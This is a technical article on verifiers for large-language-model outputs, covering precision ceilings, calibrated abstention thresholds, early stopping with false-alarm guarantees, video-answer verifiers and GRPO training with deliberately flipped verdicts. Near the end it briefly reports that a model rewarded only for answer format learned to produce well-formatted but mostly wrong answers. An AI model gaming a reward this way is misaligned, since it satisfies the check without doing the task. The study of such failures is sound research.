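Two conclusions that looked plausible after one seed did not hold after two more. The Qwen2.5 verifier had seemed the best match for Qwen3's traces, but its lead over the Qwen3 verifier averaged 0.4 points over three seeds, and it trailed on one of them. Verifiers from the same family as the generator had also seemed better, but their advantage was 1.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 3.0.

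All nine verifiers did worse than the original one on the older hard problems. The new labels may not be the only cause, since these verifiers also trained on fewer older labels. Three quarters of 10,778 is about 8,100 older labels, roughly a quarter of the 31,701 the original verifier had. Training on all 31,701 plus the new labels would separate the two explanations.

### When the generator changes

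A better generator makes different mistakes, and a fixed verifier may miss them. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this with programming tasks from HumanEval and MBPP. It used each benchmark's original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to determine whether a program was correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

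They found that, among programs that passed, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Weaker models therefore have a lower precision ceiling. If a weak model's ceiling is 80% and a strong model solves 85% of tasks in one attempt, more sampling can't make the weak model match the strong one. Several of the models they tested had ceilings below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

Iyengar describes a result from the same data that sounds like the opposite. Among *wrong* programs, those from stronger models passed the original tests more often. On HumanEval the rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.97 over 17 models. On MBPP the correlation was 0.95 over ten models. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but the two results use different denominators. Both can be true, as this example with 1,000 programs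 from each model shows:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, all passing | 100 | 800 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 200 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 45 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 30% |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 31% | 7% |

The strong model's errors are harder to catch, but it makes so few that a passing program is still more likely to be correct. A developer who assumed the false positive rate would stay at 5% after switching to the strong model would expect 10 wrong programs to pass, but 60 would.

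A false positive may also do more harm than a correct program does good. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong program that passed a value of −4. Even with no penalty for sampling, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison. Easy tasks usually produce a passing program within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

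For verifiers that give a score, much of the problem comes from using a fixed threshold. Iyengar compared MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under 19 reward models. With the same threshold for both generators, wrong answers from the larger model passed more often under 16 of the 19. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9 of the 19, about as many as expected by chance.

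This pattern suggests that the reward models give higher scores to all traces from the larger model, whether right or wrong. Suppose a threshold of 0.6 accepts 90% of the smaller model's correct traces and 20% of its wrong ones. If every score for the larger model is 0.1 higher, a threshold of 0.7 gives the same rates for its traces. Such a shift would not affect best-of-N when all candidates come from one model, but if they came from both, a wrong trace from the larger model could outscore a correct one from the smaller model.

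Resetting the threshold requires labelled correct traces from the new generator. With 50 such traces, a measured acceptance rate of 90% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Unit tests have no threshold to adjust, so the only remedy is to write better tests.

### A limit on wrong answers

A developer can use a separate calibration set to choose a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) uses such a threshold, $\lambda$, to decide when a system should decline to answer. The system takes a weighted vote and measures confidence as the winning answer's share of the total weight. It answers only if this share exceeds $\lambda$. In the eight-trace example, 42 has 2.1 of the total weight of 4.0, a share of 0.525.

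To choose $\lambda$, they run the system on $n$ labelled questions and count the ones it would answer wrongly. Declining to answer does not count as an error. For a target error rate $a$, they take the smallest $\lambda$ at which the share of wrong answers is at most

$$a-\frac{1-a}{n}.$$

With 200 questions and a target of 5%, the formula allows nine wrong answers. It in effect counts the next question as a tenth error, and ten errors in 201 questions is just under 5%.

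The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 200 calibration questions and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this condition. If the threshold were set using all 201 questions so that at most ten had wrong answers, the chance that the new question was among them would be at most 10/201, because each question is equally likely to be the new one. The threshold chosen from the 200 alone is at least as strict, so the same bound applies.

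The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of *all* questions. A system that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong meets a 5% target, although its answers are no better than coin flips. Let $A$ be the accuracy on the questions it answers. If the vote is right with probability $v$, and the threshold keeps a share $R$ of right answers and $W$ of wrong ones, then

$$A=\frac{vR}{vR+(1-v)W}.$$

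With $v=0.8$, $R=0.95$ and $W=0.5$, accuracy rises to 88%. If $R$ and $W$ are equal, it stays at 80% no matter how many questions the system declines. Abstaining helped little on HotpotQA, where confidence was similar for right and wrong answers.

The main result is 90.1% accuracy on GSM8K while declining fewer than 5% of questions, compared with 82% for a majority vote. The 82% matches DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the four generators, with 16 traces per question. Abstention can't explain the whole gain, because a system with 82% accuracy that declined 5% of questions would reach only 86.3%, even if it would have gotten all of those questions wrong. The rest must come from weighting the votes by a score. About 9% of all questions still get a wrong answer, which fits a target of 10% but not 5%.

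Gu and colleagues repeated each experiment with 20 random splits into calibration and test questions. Average error rates were close to or below the targets, but they varied by about two percentage points from split to split. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can produce a threshold that is too lenient. A strict target can also make the system useless. On MATH with Gemma-4-E4B and a 5% target, the version based on an unweighted vote answered fewer than 1% of questions.

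### A limit on false alarms

A developer who wants to stop failing traces early needs a different guarantee, a limit on how many good traces the system stops. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) provides one for any verifier that scores a trace after each step. Repeated checking makes this limit hard to guarantee. If each of ten checks independently had a 5% chance of stopping a good trace, together they would stop about 40% of good traces.

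After step $t$, the method compares how likely the scores so far are for failing and for successful traces:

$$M_t=\frac{P(S_1,\dots,S_t\mid\text{fails})}{P(S_1,\dots,S_t\mid\text{succeeds})}.$$

A logistic regression trained on part of the calibration data estimates this ratio. Suppose 60% of traces succeed, and after three steps the regression gives a trace a 20% chance of success. The odds of failure have risen sixfold, from 0.67 to 4, so $M_3=6$. If the ratio were exact, stopping a trace when $M_t$ reached $1/a$ would stop at most a share $a$ of successful traces, however many checks there were. This follows from Ville's inequality.

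Because the estimated ratio is not exact, the researchers set the threshold with the rest of the calibration data. They record the highest $M_t$ that each successful trace reaches at any step and choose a threshold near the top of those values. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration data, at most a share $a$ of future successful traces will exceed it. This requires at least

$$n=\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-a)}$$

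successful traces. With fewer, even the highest recorded value could be too low, and the method never stops a trace. For an overall false alarm rate of 10%, the researchers use $a=0.09$ and $\delta=0.01$, which requires 49 successful traces. A 5% rate requires 116.

Calibrated scores alone do not provide this guarantee. Suppose 90 of 100 traces score 0.1 and nine of them succeed, while the other ten score 1.0 and all succeed. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but a rule that stops every trace scoring below 0.2 would stop nine of the 19 successful traces, a false alarm rate of 47%.

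The experiments covered two tool-using agents and Claude Sonnet 4. On HotpotQA, with false alarms limited to 40%, the raw verifier score caught 84% of failing traces but also stopped 60% of successful ones. E-valuator caught 78% and stopped 31%. Applying the same threshold procedure directly to the verifier's scores also stayed within the limit, but caught only 36% of failing traces. Most of the method's ability to detect failures therefore comes from the density ratio.

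Token savings were modest. On MATH, E-valuator used 84% of the original tokens, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. The other verifier-based rules needed more than 98% of the original tokens for similar accuracy.

### How shift breaks the guarantees

Sadhuka and colleagues assume independent traces from a fixed source, a slightly stronger condition than exchangeability. Neither guarantee holds if the source changes. Suppose a system gets 2% of easy questions and 17% of hard ones wrong at its chosen threshold. If 20% of the calibration questions are hard, the overall error rate is 5%. If 60% of users' questions are hard, the rate rises to 11% with the same verifier and threshold.

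Replacing the generator has a similar effect, since the calibration traces no longer resemble the new ones. Choosing among many verifiers by their results on the calibration questions does too, because the selected verifier will tend to do better on those questions than on others. The 81 geometry problems that the researchers used repeatedly would therefore be a poor calibration set for the verifier they favoured.

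A fresh labelled sample can reveal the change. If the true error rate were still 5%, a sample of 100 questions would contain 11 or more wrong answers only about 1% of the time. If the developer found that many, they could recalibrate on questions from the new source.

### How many labels it takes to learn a verifier

The calibration methods start from an existing verifier. Learning theory gives a bound on the number of labels needed to choose one from a finite set $H$ of candidates. Suppose one candidate makes no mistakes, and the developer picks any candidate that agrees with all $m$ labels. A candidate with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ agrees with $m$ independent labels with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Adding up this probability over all candidates shows that

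$$m\ge\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

labels are enough to rule out every such candidate with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a million candidates, an error rate of 5% and 99% confidence, this is 369 labels. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 14.

If no candidate is perfect, the developer must estimate error rates instead. Estimating the error rates of all million candidates to within 5 percentage points, with the same confidence, takes about 3,800 labels by the standard bound. In both cases the labels must be independent, so several traces of one problem don't count as separate examples.

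The bound is of little use for large neural networks. Ten million adjustable parameters of 16 bits each allow $2^{160{,}000{,}000}$ different verifiers, and the first formula then gives a requirement of about 2.2 billion labels. The geometry verifier learned something useful from 31,701 labels, but only tests on held-out problems could show that.

These bounds also assume that future traces come from the same source as the labelled ones. A different procedure works even if the traces change arbitrarily, as long as one candidate is always right and the developer learns the correct answer after each decision. It takes a majority vote among the remaining candidates, then removes every candidate that was wrong. Each mistaken vote removes at least half of them, so starting with a million candidates, the procedure makes at most 19 mistakes.

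A developer who can't tolerate false positives could accept a trace only when every remaining candidate verifier accepts it. Since the perfect candidate is always among them, this rule never accepts a wrong trace. But each wrongly rejected trace may eliminate only one candidate, so the rule could reject up to 999,999 correct traces.

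## Video question answering and whether a verifier selects or solves

Testing on held-out problems measures how often a system with a verifier is right, but not where its accuracy comes from. A strong verifier can beat a majority vote by answering the question itself, even if it doesn't judge candidates well. If the verifier would do as well alone, the developer could drop the generator. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study from Meta, separates the effect of judging candidates from that of answering directly, using multiple-choice questions about videos.

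The generator is Qwen3.5-27B, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. It receives frames from a video and writes eight traces, each ending in an option letter. A second vision-language model, the verifier, receives its own frames from the same video and picks one of the eight answers. The researchers then ask the verifier the same questions without showing it the candidates. The *Selection Increment* is its accuracy when selecting minus its accuracy alone. The margin over the vote therefore splits into two parts:

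$$\text{selecting}-\text{vote}=\underbrace{(\text{selecting}-\text{alone})}_{\text{Selection Increment}}+(\text{alone}-\text{vote}).$$

The table gives results for two verifiers, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on three video benchmarks. The accuracies for the verifier alone can be calculated from the other columns.

| Benchmark and verifier | Vote | Alone | Selecting | Selection Increment | Margin over vote |
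|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempCompass, Muse | 79.2 | 88.3 | 87.2 | −1.1 | +7.9 |
| TempCompass, GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.1 | 87.4 | 88.5 | +1.2 | +9.4 |
| MLVU-Test, Muse | 73.2 | 68.3 | 74.0 | +5.7 | +0.8 |
| MLVU-Test, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.9 | 59.7 | 70.9 | +11.2 | −2.0 |
| VRBench, Muse | 91.0 | 84.1 | 87.8 | +3.7 | −3.3 |
| VRBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.9 | 85.3 | 89.3 | +4.0 | −1.6 |

On TempCompass, Muse beats the vote by 9.02 points when it answers alone and by 7.94 points when it sees the candidates, so seeing them lowered its score by 1.08 points. On MLVU-Test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13 points below the vote when it answered alone. Seeing the candidates raised its score by 11 points, which still left it below the vote.

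In these six cases, a verifier clearly beat the vote only where it already did so alone. Headroom predicted gains poorly. It was about 14 points on MLVU-Test, where neither verifier gained significantly, and 11 on TempCompass, where both did. When the researchers replaced the TempCompass candidates with ones from Muse, the vote's accuracy rose to 87.5% and the Muse verifier's lead disappeared.

### Answers from outside the pool

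A verifier asked to select among traces can return a letter that none of them gave. Ordinary scoring counts that answer if it is right, so the verifier's accuracy can exceed coverage. *Selecting or Solving?* also applies a strict rule, which counts a correct answer only if it appears among the candidates.

Muse gave an answer that the generator had not produced on 4.7% of TempCompass questions, and those answers were usually right. Strict scoring, which counts them as wrong, lowers Muse's accuracy from 87.2% to 83.3% and its margin over the vote from 7.9 points to about 4.1. Nearly half of the gain over the vote therefore came from those answers.

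### Five verifiers on one pool

The researchers also ran five verifiers on the same candidates for Video-Holmes, a set of 1,837 reasoning questions with six options each. Majority vote scored 58.9%, a random trace scored 55.6%, and coverage was 78.8%.

| Verifier | Alone | Selecting | Selection Increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27.7 | 56.4 | +28.7 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5 | 51.8 | +19.3 |
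| InternVL3-8B | 39.7 | 57.3 | +17.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7 | 58.6 | +10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1 | 62.0 | +7.9 |

The increment falls as a verifier's accuracy when answering alone rises, and much of this is arithmetic. Picking a trace at random would be correct 55.6% of the time, which would give Phi an increment of 23.1 points. Its actual increment was 19.3 points, so its selections were less accurate than chance.

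A verifier can also get a large increment by choosing the most frequent answer. When Qwen3.5-27B checked its own candidates, its selection matched the most frequent answer on 95.1% of TempCompass questions. Agrawal and colleagues guard against this in their text experiments by showing verifiers one solution per distinct answer and withholding the vote counts.

Qwen's 27.7% is too low to be its true accuracy when solving alone, since the same model scores 55.6% as the generator. A limit of 1,024 tokens cut off many of its answers when it solved alone. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its selection accuracy was 58.95%, almost exactly the same as the vote's. If its accuracy alone is near 55.6%, its increment is about 3 points instead of 28.7.

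GPT-5.6 Sol's results are the best evidence that a verifier can select rather than just solve. It scored 4.8 points below the vote when answering alone but 3.1 points above it when given the candidates. Under strict scoring, the lead shrinks to 1.8 points and is no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Qwen's failure to improve on its own vote fits *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which found that models gain little from checking their own solutions. Verifiers from a different model family often helped more, and the gain shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike.

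### Solving as part of checking

Verifiers that read full solutions to text problems often solve the problem too. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models as judges of one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. The verifiers tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the solution's. In one case, GPT-4o calculated 1/5 when the right answer was 1/3, and rejected a correct solution. On hard problems, GPT-4o made this kind of mistake in 39.1% of its rejections of correct solutions.

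On multiple-choice questions, this strategy can do worse than guessing. Suppose there are three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct trace and accepts about half of the wrong traces, those that give the same wrong answer. Its true positive rate is 0 and its true negative rate (the share of wrong traces it rejects) is about 0.5. These average about 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip.

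Checking can still be worthwhile when it barely improves on the verifier's own accuracy, because a verdict may take fewer tokens than a solution. On 181 mathematics problems, GPT-4o alone was right 95.2% of the time and wrote 482 tokens per answer. When it instead checked traces from the small model Qwen3-4B, the traces it accepted were right 95.4% of the time, and each check took 193 tokens. A system that submits the first accepted trace would keep most of this saving, but checking all 64 traces would use about 12,000 GPT-4o tokens.

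### A preference for the first option

A weak verifier may choose an answer by its position in the list. On EgoSchema, a video benchmark with five options, Phi-3.5-Vision with 48 frames chose A 8 percentage points more often than A was correct. It chose E, the most common correct answer, 10 points less often than E was correct. The stronger verifiers chose A at most 1.4 points too often. Avoiding the last option was more widespread, occurring in 21 of 22 combinations of verifier and benchmark.

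Phi chose A too often only when it replied with a bare letter instead of the requested "Answer: A" format. On MLVU-Test with 24 frames, it did this for 197 of 502 questions and chose A 27.9 points too often on them. InternVL3-38B chose A only 1 point too often on the same 197 questions, so the questions were not the cause. A scoring script that discarded badly formatted replies would have hidden the bias.

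### Which wrong answers to test on

Developers usually choose between verifiers by comparing their accuracy on a validation set. Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, show that which verifier scores higher can depend on the kind of wrong answers in that set.

They used 400 videos from TOC-Bench, a benchmark about following objects through time, and paired a true statement about each video with two false ones, called negatives. In one video, some jars are partly hidden when a cell phone first appears. The *event-denial* negative is that the phone never appears. The *content-matched* negative keeps the event but changes the detail, so that the jars are fully visible when the phone first appears. For each type of negative, two outside annotators both confirmed the true and false labels on 383 of the 400 videos.

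The verifier chooses between the true statement and one false one. Weng and Huang average over both orders of the statements so that a preference for the first option doesn't favour either. The table gives the verifier's accuracy when it answers without writing any reasoning. The last column gives the accuracy of best-of-five selection on real answers from another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It shows a range where the correctness of a few answers is unknown.

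| Verifier | Event denial | Event denial, no video | Content-matched | Best-of-five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 81.9 | 66.9 | 54.1 | 47.8–48.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.4 | 2.9 | 64.4 | 53.3–53.5 |
| GLM-4.5V | 61.1 | 43.1 | 55.6 | 50.5–50.8 |
| Molmo2-8B | 30.6 | 40.6 | 57.5 | 46.5 |

InternVL appears to be by far the best at rejecting statements that deny an event happened, but it rejects two thirds of them even without the video, apparently because it tends to choose statements in which the event happens. It is barely better than chance at rejecting statements with changed details.

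To measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing on the wrong type, Weng and Huang compared eight candidates, which were the four models with and without written reasoning. They repeatedly chose a verifier on 320 videos and tested it on the other 80. Choosing by event-denial accuracy always selected InternVL without reasoning, which scored 54.1% on the held-out content-matched pairs. Choosing by content-matched accuracy always selected one of the two Qwen versions and gave 63.0%. The difference, which they call the *selection cost*, is 8.9 points (95% interval 2.5 to 15.3). On a single split into two halves of 200 videos, it was 4.8 points and not significant.

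The test with wrong details is more relevant than the test with denied events, because the generator gets details wrong more often. Annotators classified 100 of its wrong answers and found that 73 got a detail wrong and only three denied the event. The generator's first answer was right 44% of the time, and at least one of five answers was right about 72% of the time. Selecting an answer with Qwen raised accuracy by 9 to 10 points over the first answer, and selecting with InternVL raised it by 4 to 5.

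Content-matched negatives are an imperfect substitute for real errors. The verifier that did best on them also did best in best-of-five, but Molmo came second on them and last in best-of-five. Across all four verifiers, each of the two tests has a rank correlation of 0.4 with the best-of-five order. The other 24 wrong answers fit neither type, and best-of-five scores answers one at a time instead of in pairs.

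A verifier's accuracy also depends on how it gives its verdict, so a validation score applies only to the prompt and answer format that produced it. In a later comparison with uniform prompts, written reasoning lowered Qwen's accuracy against event denials by 23.5 points but hardly changed its accuracy on content-matched pairs. In most of its wrong explanations from the original runs, Qwen concluded that the event had never happened. Reasoning helped in an artificial test in which labelled frames showed every event. Qwen had to match two videos with the same start and end but different steps between to the right sequences. It matched both correctly 9% of the time without reasoning and 100% with it.

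### A small verifier or a large one

Zhou and colleagues used validation data to decide when a large verifier is worth its cost. They compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems grouped by difficulty, defined as their models' average solve rate. Grouping also limits the distortion from pooling easy and hard problems, as described for RISC.

Within each group they used half of the problems for validation and half for testing. For each validation problem they took eight traces, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones where possible, and computed the verifier's *balanced accuracy*:

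$$\frac{\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}}{2},\qquad \text{TNR}=1-\text{FPR}.$$

On the hardest problems, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy in validation was only slightly higher than the cheaper verifier's, which favoured using the cheaper one. GPT-4o's advantage on the test half was also small. On the next group of problems, which were still hard but more often solvable, GPT-4o had a clear lead in validation and gave much better accuracy in testing.

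In a wider comparison, the gap between the two verifiers also narrowed on easy problems, where both accept most correct traces. Where the gap closed, on very easy or very hard problems, neither verifier raised accuracy by more than about 10 points, so a narrow gap did not mean that the small verifier was good.

Balanced accuracy can also favour the wrong verifier. Suppose 40% of traces are correct, and compare two verifiers:

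| Verifier | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | Share of accepted traces that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.825 | 68% |
| Strict | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.775 | 89% |

The lenient verifier has the higher balanced accuracy, but a developer who submits a random accepted trace should use the strict one. The strict verifier rejects more correct traces, but this matters little if the generator can supply others. Developers should therefore validate verifiers with the selection rule the finished system will use.

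### Controls for comparing verifiers

Every verifier should choose from the same fixed pool of traces. This removes luck in sampling and makes the comparison more precise, because only questions that exactly one verifier gets right affect the difference. Suppose two verifiers score 60% and 64% on 400 questions. If only the better verifier is right on 28 questions and only the other is right on 12, the difference of 4 points has a standard error of 1.6 points. With separate sets of questions, the standard error would be 3.4 points.

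The verifier should also answer the questions on its own, with the same frames and enough tokens to finish. A developer can then compare its accuracy when answering with the accuracy of its selections, the majority vote and a random trace. The vote is worth computing first because it needs no model calls beyond those that produced the traces. In *Selecting or Solving?*, no verifier beat the vote when the vote's accuracy was above about 87%, though only two pools were in that range.

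The wrong answers in the validation set should be real ones from the generator that the verifier will check. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematics traces from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

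## GSM8K with flipped verdicts

Even on a shared pool of traces, it is hard to say why one real verifier selects better than another, because they differ in many ways. The simplest synthetic verifier grades traces against the correct answers and flips a fixed fraction of its verdicts at random. That fraction is its only setting. With 10% of verdicts flipped, its TPR is 0.9 and its FPR is 0.1.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) applied such flips to GSM8K. The generator was OLMo-2-0425-1B, a base model with one billion parameters. It generated 32 traces for each of 512 questions, with three worked examples in the prompt. A hash of the trace and the correct answer determines each flip, so the verifier always gives the same verdict on a repeated trace.

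| Selection rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random trace | 0.209 |
| Majority vote | 0.455 |
| Best-of-32, perfect verdicts | 0.772 |
| Best-of-32, 10% flipped | 0.531 |
| Best-of-32, 30% flipped | 0.287 |
| Best-of-32, 50% flipped | 0.211 |
| Best-of-32, format check only | 0.213 |

With perfect verdicts, best-of-32 accuracy equals coverage, which is 77%, because the other 23% of questions have no correct trace. Flipping 10% of the verdicts removes 43% of the possible gain over picking a trace at random. With 30% flipped, the verifier still judges 70% of traces correctly, but selecting with it is much less accurate than voting without a verifier. By interpolation between these two results, the two methods would be equally accurate at a flip rate of about 16%.

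### The precision ceiling

A short calculation explains most of this loss. Suppose the generator solves a problem with probability $p$, and the verifier has a TPR of $T$ and an FPR of $F$. Out of many traces, a share $pT$ are correct and accepted, and a share $(1-p)F$ are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted traces that are correct is therefore

$$\frac{pT}{pT+(1-p)F}.$$

At $p=0.209$ this precision ceiling is 0.70 with 10% flips and 0.38 with 30%. With 50% flips, $T$ and $F$ are equal and the ceiling is $p$.

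More traces only make it more likely that the verifier accepts at least one. With 10% of verdicts flipped, and a random choice when the verifier rejects every trace, accuracy on such a problem is 0.51 with four traces, 0.65 with eight and 0.70 with 16, after which it stops rising. A perfect verifier would reach 0.98 with 16 traces.

An acceptance multiplies the odds that a trace is correct by $T/F$, which is 9 when 10% of verdicts are flipped and 2.3 when 30% are. At this solve rate, a ceiling of 0.90 requires a ratio of 34, or a flip rate below 3%. Because most traces are wrong, false acceptances matter more than false rejections. Halving the FPR from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the ceiling from 0.70 to 0.83, while raising the TPR from 0.9 to 1 raises it only to 0.73.

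The format check shows that a verifier can have a high TPR and still be of little use. It accepts any trace that has the required tags around its reasoning and answer, whether or not the answer is correct. When Hou ran the same generator and prompt on the GSM8K test set, 18.3% of traces were correct, nearly all with the right tags, and another 75.9% had the right tags but a wrong answer, so the check has a TPR of about 1 and an FPR of about 0.93. At $p=0.209$ its ceiling is 0.22, close to the measured 0.213.

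### Why the measured accuracy is lower

Best-of-32 scored 0.531 with 10% of verdicts flipped and 0.287 with 30% flipped, below the ceilings of 0.70 and 0.38. Those ceilings are calculated as if every question were equally hard. When $T$ is greater than $F$, the ceiling rises steeply at low solve rates and flattens at high ones, so calculating it from the average solve rate gives too high a value, as it does for coverage. For example, if the generator never solves half the questions and solves the rest 41.8% of the time, the average solve rate is still 0.209. With 10% flips, the ceiling is then 0 on the first half and 0.87 on the second, which averages 0.43 instead of 0.70.

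The same effect is visible in the real data. If the 77% of questions with a correct trace all had the same solve rate, it would be 0.27, and the overall ceiling with 10% flips would be 0.59. Their solve rates surely vary too. A beta distribution, a flexible curve for proportions, can match both the average solve rate of 0.209 and the coverage of 0.772. Averaging the ceiling over that distribution gives 0.52 for 10% flips and 0.32 for 30%. Unequal difficulty accounts for the whole shortfall at 10% and about two thirds of it at 30%. The remaining 0.03 at 30% is small enough to be chance with 512 questions.

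*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) calculates how often accepted traces are wrong on hard problems, assuming a verifier that accepts every correct trace and a small share of wrong ones. With an FPR of 1%, 9% of the accepted traces are wrong on a problem where the verifier accepts one trace in ten. About half are wrong where it accepts one in 50, and all are wrong where it accepts one in 100. When human experts rechecked accepted responses to real problems, they also found more wrong ones on problems that had needed more samples.

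### Ties among accepted traces

Hou instead attributes the loss to the best candidates having nearly equal scores, which turns a small chance of error per trace into a large chance of picking the wrong winner. In Hou's account, this chance grows with the number of traces.

That fits yes-or-no verdicts poorly. All accepted traces have the same score, and any tie-breaking rule that ignores correctness amounts to a random choice among them. The chance that the chosen trace is correct then equals the precision ceiling, which does not fall as traces are added.

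The account does suit verifiers with graded scores. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) flips the results of individual unit tests and uses the share of tests passed as the training reward. With 20 tests and 10% flips, a correct program passes 18 on average. A program that would fail two tests without flips passes 16.4 on average, and outscores a given correct program about 13% of the time. Among a hundred such programs, a few are likely to get the highest scores, so extra traces can lower accuracy. OpenAI's 2021 verifier, which also gave graded scores, lost accuracy beyond 400 traces.

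Breaking ties at random also ignores any agreement among the accepted traces. In the eight-trace example, four traces answer 36, three answer 42, which is correct, and one answers 40. The next table shows how often each rule would return 42 if a synthetic verifier judged these traces.

| Rule | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over all traces | 0 | 0 |
| Random accepted trace | 0.87 | 0.61 |
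| Majority vote over accepted traces | 0.98 | 0.75 |

Hou tested the vote and best-of-N separately, so the 0.287 at 30% flips probably understates what those verdicts could achieve. The combined rule works because the flips are independent. Each flip removes or admits one trace, so several must occur together to change the winner. A verifier that accepted every trace ending in 36 would make the rule fail, so correlated errors need separate simulations.

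### The same verdicts as a training reward

Hou also trained the generator with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), using the flipped verdicts as rewards. The model writes eight traces for each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Over 80 steps with perfect verdicts, test accuracy rose from 18.3% to 44.4%. Two runs with 10% of verdicts flipped reached 42.1% and 45.9%.

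The table compares how much of the attainable gain each use of the verifier keeps. Training figures are for two separate runs.

| Verdicts | Selection, best-of-32 | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% flipped | 57% | 91%, 106% |
| 30% flipped | 14% | 61%, 83% |
| Format check only | 1% | 30%, 16% |

The order of the two columns is clearer than the exact percentages. The run with perfect verdicts, the baseline for all the training figures, has only one seed. The training figures for 30% flips also come from a different set of questions, after 60 steps.

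Training tolerates random flips because it averages over many traces. With flip rate $\varepsilon$, a correct trace receives an average reward of $1-\varepsilon$ and a wrong one receives $\varepsilon$. At 10% flips the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8, but the updates still favour correct traces on average, and the errors largely cancel over about 20,000 traces. Best-of-N submits only one trace per question, so a single false acceptance can make the submitted answer wrong. The format check harms training as well as best-of-N, because its errors favour the same kind of wrong trace every time and so don't cancel. The model trained with it used the right format in 97% of its answers, but most of those answers were wrong.

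Hou argues that GRPO cancels the shrinkage exactly by dividing rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which would be true if every reward shrank by the same factor. But flipped rewards are still zeros and ones, so their spread does not shrink with the gap. At a solve rate of 0.209, flipping 10% of verdicts reduces the gap from 2.46 standard deviations to 1.81, a loss of about a quarter. The optimiser rescales its updates and may make up for some of that loss.

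### Verifiers built from fewer tests

Flips are spread evenly over all traces, whereas a real test suite misses particular bugs. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) built synthetic verifiers that also miss particular bugs. They took 28 competitive programming problems that Qwen3-8B solves sometimes but less than 70% of the time, sampled 512 programs for each, and used the full test suite to sort them into correct and wrong. For each problem, they chose a small set of tests that together rejected as close to 25%, 50% or 75% of the wrong programs as possible.

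Some of the candidate tests were new inputs written by Qwen3-8B. The researchers kept one of these inputs only if all the correct programs gave the same output for it, so these verifiers reject hardly any correct programs. One or two tests were usually enough, and the strongest of the three verifiers used 1.5 on average, compared with about 40 in the full suite.

With a TPR of 1 and FPRs of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the precision ceilings at $p=0.209$ would be 0.26, 0.35 and 0.51. Even the highest is well below the 0.70 ceiling for a grader with 10% of its verdicts flipped, although that grader rejects a tenth of correct traces. At a fixed $p$, the ceiling depends only on $T/F$, the ratio of TPR to FPR, which is 4 for the grader with an FPR of 0.25 and 9 for the flipped grader.

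Yoshiyama and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were correct, which is the quantity the ceiling describes. As the verifier weakened, this share fell for all three methods that depended on a verifier. The accuracy of their own method, which trains the generator on practice problems it writes, barely changed.

The rejection rates hold only for the programs used to choose the tests, so a verifier built to reject 75% of Qwen3-8B's wrong programs could reject a larger or smaller share of the trained model's wrong programs.

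### Shuffled scores

For verifiers that give scores, Tang, Chen and Cavallaro (2025), in *Test-Time Calibration for Parallel Sampling in LLM Reasoning*, used another kind of damage. They took a real verifier's scores on MATH-500 and shuffled a share $r$ of them among the traces of the same problem. The set of scores stays the same, while the link between score and correctness weakens. If the original AUC is $A$, the expected AUC after shuffling is

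$$(1-r)A+\frac{r}{2},$$

so an experimenter can set it to any value between $A$ and 0.5. The table gives the accuracy of a weighted vote over 64 traces from two small generators.

| Scores shuffled | AUC, Llama-3.2-1B | Accuracy | AUC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.840 | 48.4 | 0.759 | 75.9 |
| 25% | 0.762 | 47.7 | 0.696 | 75.8 |
| 50% | 0.670 | 46.2 | 0.632 | 75.6 |
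| 75% | 0.588 | 44.4 | 0.566 | 75.6 |
| All | 0.499 | 41.2 | 0.502 | 75.6 |

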